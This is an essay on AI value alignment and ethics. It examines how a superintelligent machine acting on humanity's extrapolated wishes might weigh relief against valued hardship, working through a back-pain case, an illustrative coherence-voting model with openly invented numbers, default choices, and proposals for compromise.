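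Idealization doesn't have to be perfect to help Fred. A commenter on *Against utilitarianism* imagined Alice spending a day reading a good book and Bob spending it being beaten up by angry baboons. The commenter could tell whose day was better without having experienced every possible life. Gwern objected that we can also tell whether some computer programs will stop running, although Alan Turing proved that no general method can do this for all of them. Both points seem right. We can be sure about many comparisons between lives without being able to rank all lives. Another commenter thought that a good theory should leave some lives unranked, much as a good definition of baldness leaves some cases undecided. Murphy likewise suggested that a theory that required less information might escape Sobel's criticisms.

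Small corrections are also easier to check, because we can explain the resulting wish to the person and see whether she agrees. We can't run that test on a self fifty years wiser. But small corrections leave more of a person's mistakes in place, including the low expectations of people like the widows near Calcutta, who might need years of better conditions before they asked for anything. If the better conditions come first, though, each further correction can still be small.

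### One woman, asked three ways

A 55-year-old woman has had back pain for twelve years, and surgery can't fix it. A machine could end it tomorrow, and researchers expect to find a treatment in ten years. If someone asks her today whether the machine should wait for the researchers, she says that she can manage and that others have it worse. The answers that follow are guesses, but they show how much depends on how the question is asked.

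**With a few more facts.** Suppose she learns that the machine's help is unlimited, so curing her would take nothing from anyone else, and she clearly remembers what a month without pain was like. She would probably ask for the cure at once, because her patience depended on a false belief and on having forgotten life without pain. Someone can explain this to her in a few minutes. If she still says no, perhaps out of regard for the researchers, the machine should accept her answer.

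**Fully informed and calm.** Railton might imagine her knowing everything relevant, free of pain for twenty years and looking back. She remembers a close friend she met at the pain clinic and a patience she is proud of. She has seen how much the researchers loved their work. She may well say that the ten years were bearable. But if the designer made her live through one ordinary bad night before answering, she might say the opposite, and it would be hard to call either version of her less informed. Her being glad later also would not mean that she consents now to ten more years of pain.

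**Far abler and very long-lived.** At 55 she might expect about thirty more years, so a ten-year wait would take a third of them. With the 1,400 years that Bostrom thinks superintelligent medicine might give people, it would take less than 1%. A self with that much time could regard ten years of backache as minor. She could also find the researchers' problem so easy that waiting for them seemed absurd. The first possibility favors waiting and the second favors immediate relief, and her present self would have trouble judging either.

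Yudkowsky's rule that distant selves can stop a machine more easily than they can direct it works badly here. A distant self who says "Don't cure her yet" is asking the machine to hold back, so the machine might leave a patient in pain at the request of someone she can't understand. The rule makes sense only if holding back is safe, which it isn't for someone in pain.

Suppose she is also building a wooden boat in her garage, and the machine could finish it overnight. If she knew a few more facts, such as how good the machine's boat would be, she would probably still tell it to leave hers alone. Looking back calmly after twenty years, she would probably be glad it had. A very long-lived version of her is harder to predict, since she may have built hundreds of boats by then and stopped caring about them. But the first two versions agree about the boat, without any adjustment for how much pain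 the adviser should feel.

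## How divided wishes could become action

The woman with back pain can have her back cured and still build her own boat, because both choices are hers to make. A machine that acted for all of humanity would also face questions where one person's wish affects everyone else, and people might still disagree about those however long they thought. Its designers would have to decide what it does in those cases.

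### Numbers, strength and clarity

In Yudkowsky's 2004 scheme, the machine acts where people's extrapolated wishes cohere, rather than holding an ordinary vote. Wishes cohere when many people strongly agree and few strongly disagree. Coherence rises as more people want something, and as they want it with stronger emotion or a more settled philosophy. Opposition lowers it. Support adds less if it is muddled or hard to predict, and opposition subtracts less if it is muddled. So a strong, clear preference held by 10% of humanity might be enough to counter a minor, muddled one held by 60%.

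Suppose 60% of people vaguely feel that children should no longer have to learn arithmetic, but would be embarrassed if their own children couldn't add. Suppose also that 10%, many of them teachers, are sure that children would lose something important if they didn't learn it. The machine would probably let the lessons continue.

Two more rules make the machine cautious. Coherence should be easier to counter than to create, and steering people toward a particular outcome should take more agreement than preventing one. Yudkowsky illustrated the second rule with cheesecake. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our very distant future selves would value cheesecake enormously, for reasons nobody alive can understand. He thought this might be a poor reason to encourage people to fill their lives with cheesecake, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying existing cheesecakes. If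 people's wishes were too chaotic to read, the machine should leave the question pending, call a programmer or shut itself down safely rather than guess.

He expected reflection to resolve much disagreement, since people often disagree because they have a fact wrong or haven't thought of a better solution. He also thought that kind wishes add up while hostile ones cancel out. Two peoples who hate each other want opposite things, but Gandhi and Martin Luther King both loved everyone, so their wishes reinforced each other. Even so, he expected the most agreement about the most obvious needs. That gives some reason to expect agreement about malaria, but much less reason to expect it about dull jobs or difficult exams.

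Before finishing the essay, Yudkowsky moved these rules out of the machine's starting design and into a list of "auxiliary dynamics", optional features of a pleasant world that humanity could adopt or reject. He was worried about inertia, because a rule that favors opponents of change is itself harder to repeal. Suppose 60% of people want to abolish such a rule and 35% want to keep it, all equally strongly. If opposition counts double, the 60 points for abolition lose to 70 against, and the rule stays. He wanted a strong enough majority to be able to rewrite the starting rules entirely. A defense of restraint that relies on the cautious rules could therefore fail, because humanity might vote them away.

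### A model with invented numbers

Yudkowsky gave no formula for coherence, so this section uses its own model, with made-up numbers, to show how such rules behave. Support for a proposal is the share of people who want it multiplied by how strongly they want it, on a scale from 0 to 1, with muddled wishes scoring low. Opposition is calculated the same way and then doubled, because blocking a proposal is supposed to be easier than passing it. The machine acts only if support is greater than opposition.

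| Proposal | Support | Opposition, doubled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cure malaria | 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855 | 0.02 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.02 | Passes |
| End all ordinary hardship | 0.60 × 0.5 = 0.30 | 0.20 × 0.9 × 2 = 0.36 | Fails |
| Leave ordinary hardship in place | 0.20 × 0.9 = 0.18 | 0.60 × 0.5 × 2 = 0.60 | Fails |

Ordinary hardship covers troubles that seldom kill anyone, such as sore backs, dull jobs and failed exams. In the second row, most people mildly want to be rid of it, but a fifth of humanity is convinced that life would be empty without it.

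The malaria result hardly depends on the exact numbers, since opposition would be only 0.10 even if everyone outside the 95% opposed the cure as strongly as possible. The second result is much more sensitive to the numbers. If the 60% cared at a strength of 0.65, support would rise to 0.39 and the proposal would pass. An idealization that kept people's memories of pain vivid might easily make that much difference.

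In the third row, the people and their feelings are the same, but the machine now needs support for leaving hardship where it is. This proposal also fails, so the outcome depends entirely on what the machine does by default. In this model, the default decides whenever neither side outweighs the other by more than two to one before opposition is doubled. Here the weights are 0.30 for relief and 0.18 against. Without doubling, relief would win. If opposition counted triple, the default would decide even more questions.

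Part of the trouble is that "all ordinary hardship" covers so many different things. If the machine asked about each hardship separately, ending back pain would probably pass easily, while a proposal that nobody should ever fail an exam might not. Arbital describes a "parliamentary model", proposed by Bostrom for a related problem, in which each side has limited influence and can use much of it on the decisions it cares about most. The page uses this model to reassure vegans that even a small group strongly opposed to hurting animals should be able to prevent it, since few people would gain much from it once a superintelligence could give them what they need. People who love difficulty would also have limited influence, and they would presumably use it to protect crafts and contests before using any to preserve strangers' back pain.

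### What the machine does when nothing passes

A running machine that knows what people want, and could easily give it to them, is choosing between two futures even if it leaves hardship alone. Someone who favors restraint may say that such a machine isn't doing anything, so it needs nobody's permission. Yudkowsky made a similar point about the machine's programmers, writing that until they set it irrevocably in motion they can always say no, and humanity will be "no worse off than before". That is true of a machine that nobody starts, but not of one that is already running.

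Yudkowsky took a similar view of the machine itself. In June 2004 Michael Roy Ames, a member of his mailing list, described humanity's collective volition as data that an AI would use to work out what people want. Yudkowsky replied that the volition really is doing something, because the AI "defines itself as an approximation to collective volition". If so, a machine that leaves a woman in pain does it on humanity's behalf, and the rest of us would share responsibility for her pain, much as taxpayers share responsibility for a long hospital waiting list.

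The risk of an irreversible mistake is still a good reason for the machine to favor holding back over acting. But that reason weakens as the machine becomes surer of its facts, and doesn't show that leaving things as they are is neutral.

A default also favors whichever situation came first. Suppose the machine ended ordinary hardship and only then asked whether people wanted it back. In the model, bringing it back would get 0.18 in support and 0.60 in opposition, so it would stay gone. If the machine asked first, ending hardship would get 0.30 in support and 0.36 in opposition, so hardship would stay. With the same people, wishes and rules, a programmer could therefore get either outcome by choosing when the machine asks.

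Arbital suggests a more sensible way for a machine to handle disagreement. Where people's wishes don't cohere, as with pizza toppings, the machine should leave them alone. But it should still give starving people pizza, with a topping they currently like, since nobody would think it helpful to withhold food until everyone agreed on toppings. Leaving people alone is a good default for toppings because it does them almost no harm, but a default that leaves people in chronic pain harms them greatly every day. People in chronic pain seldom describe such a default as neutral.

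If relief were the default, the people who valued hardship would lose out instead. Their loss could be real, but many of them could keep the hardship by refusing help, whereas a woman with back pain can't opt out of the pain. That is a strong reason to make relief the default wherever refusing it is easy.

A commenter on the Arbital page doubted that any default is beyond dispute. He imagined becoming dictator of the world tomorrow and trying not to be a jerk about it. He thought people would justifiably object whether he divided all resources equally among living people or did nothing.

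The default also affects bargaining, because it determines what each side gets if the talks fail. The same page reports Thomas Cederborg's objection to one default, in which a randomly chosen person becomes dictator. Suppose that 1% of people sincerely want to make everyone else's life hell, and that hell is 100 times as bad as a good future is good. Everyone else then faces a 1% chance of −100 and a 99% chance of at most +1, for an average of at most −0.01. They would be better off with nothing, so the 1% could demand practically everything in return for doing no harm. Yudkowsky accepted the objection. Doing nothing is a much less dangerous default, but it gives healthy people a milder advantage of the same kind, because they can hold out for a better deal while the sick get sicker.

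### Whether more reflection would settle it

None of this would matter much if people eventually agreed. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), the philosopher William MacAskill and his colleague Fin Moorhouse argue that we shouldn't count on it. They think it unlikely that, under reasonably good conditions, most people with power would both come to an accurate view of what makes the future good and be motivated to act on it.

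Their argument supports Yudkowsky's guess about obvious needs. People with different values agree about health and wealth today partly because both are useful for almost any purpose. Two such people might both want to start by ending easily curable diseases and then extreme poverty, but eventually they would disagree. For example, someone who values pleasure and someone who values getting what one wants both recommend good health now. With much better technology, the first might aim for undifferentiated bliss, with fewer and fewer wishes left to satisfy. People who love challenge and people who love rest are probably in the same position, since both want to recover from malaria but would then use their health differently.

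In his summary of the essay, MacAskill compares reflection to walking. Two people who start from the same spot and walk ten metres will still be close together whichever way they go, but after 100 miles even a slight difference in direction will have taken them far apart. Humanity has done very little reflecting so far, so people's views could still separate much further. The comparison is persuasive only if nothing draws the walkers toward the same place, and optimists about moral agreement think something does.

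In *The Moral Problem* (1994), the philosopher Michael Smith argued that moral debate has tended to bring people's views together, so rational and fully informed people would probably resolve their remaining disagreements. Hassan's *Moral Disagreement and Arational Convergence* (2019) challenges this argument. MacAskill and Moorhouse's reason for doubt is that people sometimes come to agree because of pressure. In 1890, after intense pressure from the US government, the president of the Mormon Church announced a divine revelation and the church gave up polygamy. Most Mormons now disapprove of it. The spread of liberal values may also be partly due to the outcome of the Second World War, or to how well those values suit an industrial economy.

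They also argue that convergence is doubtful whether or not there are moral facts independent of what anyone thinks. If there are, the correct view might seem alien to most people, and those who learned it might not care to follow it. If there aren't, there is little reason to expect people who start with different views and reflect in different ways to end up agreeing. Even two people who became utilitarians could disagree about which experiences are best. According to *Can We Naturalize Moral Epistemology?*, people who disagree about whether such moral facts exist could still agree about whether humanity would converge, because that is an empirical question.

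Agreement does not guarantee action either. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the world's billionaires could earn about $800 billion a year from their wealth, and that they give away about $50 billion, or 6% of that. Less than 1% of those earnings would close the gap in malaria funding, and hardly anyone seems to oppose closing it.

The essay sets a very demanding standard, however. MacAskill and Moorhouse ask whether humanity will reach something close to the best possible future, which they compare to a small island that a ship has to find. MacAskill guesses that the future, if humanity survives, will on average be worth only 5% to 10% of what it could be. A reader in the *Better Futures Discussion Thread* replied that, since MacAskill and Moorhouse themselves think the ship will probably miss the island, society would do better to improve the ship so that it reliably reaches better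 waters. Answering another reader, Moorhouse warned against thinking of a future that falls far short of the best as barren, since it might still be wildly better than the present and the joy in it would be real.

The reader's priority seems right for the choice between challenge, relief and rest. People can agree that someone's back should stop hurting without agreeing about the best possible life. The disagreement MacAskill and Moorhouse expect would come later, over what people should do once their backs are healthy, and would be much less urgent.

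### Letting people choose separately

MacAskill and Moorhouse are more hopeful about compromise than about agreement. In one of their examples, people with fairly ordinary values turn the Milky Way into their idea of utopia, while total utilitarians, who want as much happiness as possible, settle the other galaxies. Both groups get nearly everything they want. A similar compromise might settle much of the dispute about hardship. Suppose three-quarters of the determined opponents in the model want hardship only in their own lives. They would have no reason to oppose an offer of relief that anyone can turn down. That leaves 5% of humanity against the offer, which comes to 0.09 after doubling, and the offer passes with 0.30.

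Under one such arrangement, the machine guarantees everyone food, health and freedom from severe pain, and people can make life above that floor as difficult as they like. Most of the students who had to agree on a rule for dividing incomes chose something similar. A very rich society could provide the floor cheaply, so even if most people didn't care who fell below it, the few who did might be able to pay for it. MacAskill and Moorhouse similarly expect a caring minority to bargain for the welfare of digital minds.

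But somebody has to decide how high to set the floor, and that reopens the dispute over challenge and relief. Severe pain is clearly below the floor. Loneliness might be, and so might a job that makes someone miserable but not ill. Raising the floor also takes useful work away from the people who used to meet those needs, such as nurses and home helps, who may have wanted to keep it.

A floor does little for people who want to face difficulties together. It is hard to get a village to raise a barn by hand if the machine will build one overnight for anyone who asks. Such people might prefer separate communities with different rules. One valley could let the machine do everything, another could allow it only in medical emergencies, and a third could ban it. Adults could move to whichever they liked.

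Children born in the third valley would not have chosen it, which is close to one of Yudkowsky's reasons for not building a machine that starts from each person's wishes separately. The extrapolated wishes of an infant or someone with Alzheimer's disease, taken alone, might not even include being rescued. He also thought that a machine that started from everyone's wishes together could later let people go their own ways, but one that started from separate wishes could never switch to combined ones, because nobody would have the power to rewrite the rules between people. On his view, humanity might choose the valleys, but the programmers shouldn't impose them.

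In the *Better Futures Discussion Thread*, Moorhouse describes people who would be satisfied if their own "neck of the woods" went well and nothing they found repugnant happened elsewhere. Many people would find it repugnant for a child in the third valley to die of a curable disease. They might pay the valley's residents to let doctors in, and both sides might be glad of the deal, but the residents would then have learned that they could make money by threatening to keep doctors out. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a similar threat, in which Alice, who doesn't care about animals, says she will mistreat a great many of them unless Bob, who does, gives her what she wants. They think that threats could ruin much of the value of a future based on bargaining, and that it isn't obvious everyone would agree to laws preventing them. They also warn of the reverse danger, that a majority may ban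 things it doesn't much value but a minority values highly, which might include the valley's whole way of life.

The machine could instead help only on request. The woman would ask it to cure her back and leave her boat alone, and nobody would need to draw a border. This is probably the best arrangement for capable adults. It fails babies, who can't ask, and people like the widows near Calcutta, who may have learned not to expect anything. Requests can also add up to something nobody asked for. If enough families ask the machine to teach their children, the village school will close and its teacher will be out of work.

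### Problems that nobody can split

Each of these arrangements depends on giving different people different things. Malaria treatment allows this, since one patient can take a drug that another refuses. But if the only lasting remedy is to change the mosquitoes so that they can no longer carry the parasite, using it rids everyone in the region of malaria, including people who would have preferred to leave the work to human researchers.

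If the guaranteed minimum includes not dying of malaria, the machine changes the mosquitoes and the researchers lose the problem they were studying. That is the right result, but setting this minimum already puts relief ahead of challenge. Separate valleys work badly because mosquitoes cross borders. People in a valley who wanted to keep its malaria would either lose it anyway or pass it to their neighbors. If the machine waits for requests, someone must decide how many it needs. If one is enough, relief will always win because somebody will ask right away, but if everyone has to ask, a single refusal keeps the disease going for everyone. Any number in between is a voting rule, so the machine must again weigh how many people want something and how much they want it.

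For malaria, that is not a serious difficulty, because support is so lopsided. The harder cases are mild hardships that people have to share. Suppose the machine could abolish hard winters. Many people would mildly welcome this, particularly if they are old or work outdoors, while a smaller number who love snow and frozen lakes would be heartbroken. The machine can't give a skier and the pensioner next door different weather, but it could heat the pensioner's house and clear her path, which would remove most of her reason for wanting the winter gone. This would often be a better first step than a vote, because it meets the need without changing the winter everyone shares.

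The same approach might partly work for the mosquitoes. The machine could change them without explaining how, so that children stopped dying and scientists still had a puzzle to solve, though a lesser one because no patient would be waiting for the answer. Many people would surely still want the explanation, since without it they couldn't check what the machine had released into the wild, and other patients might lose a discovery that could have helped them.

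When no such solution exists, people can still choose fairly. If two people want different juices and you can carry only one, Arbital suggests finding one that the first person likes and the second doesn't mind, and otherwise flipping a coin or something similar. A divided region could take turns, with mild winters in some years and hard ones in others. Taking turns works for weather because everyone can expect to be there for the next turn, but a fatal disease would kill some people before their turn came.
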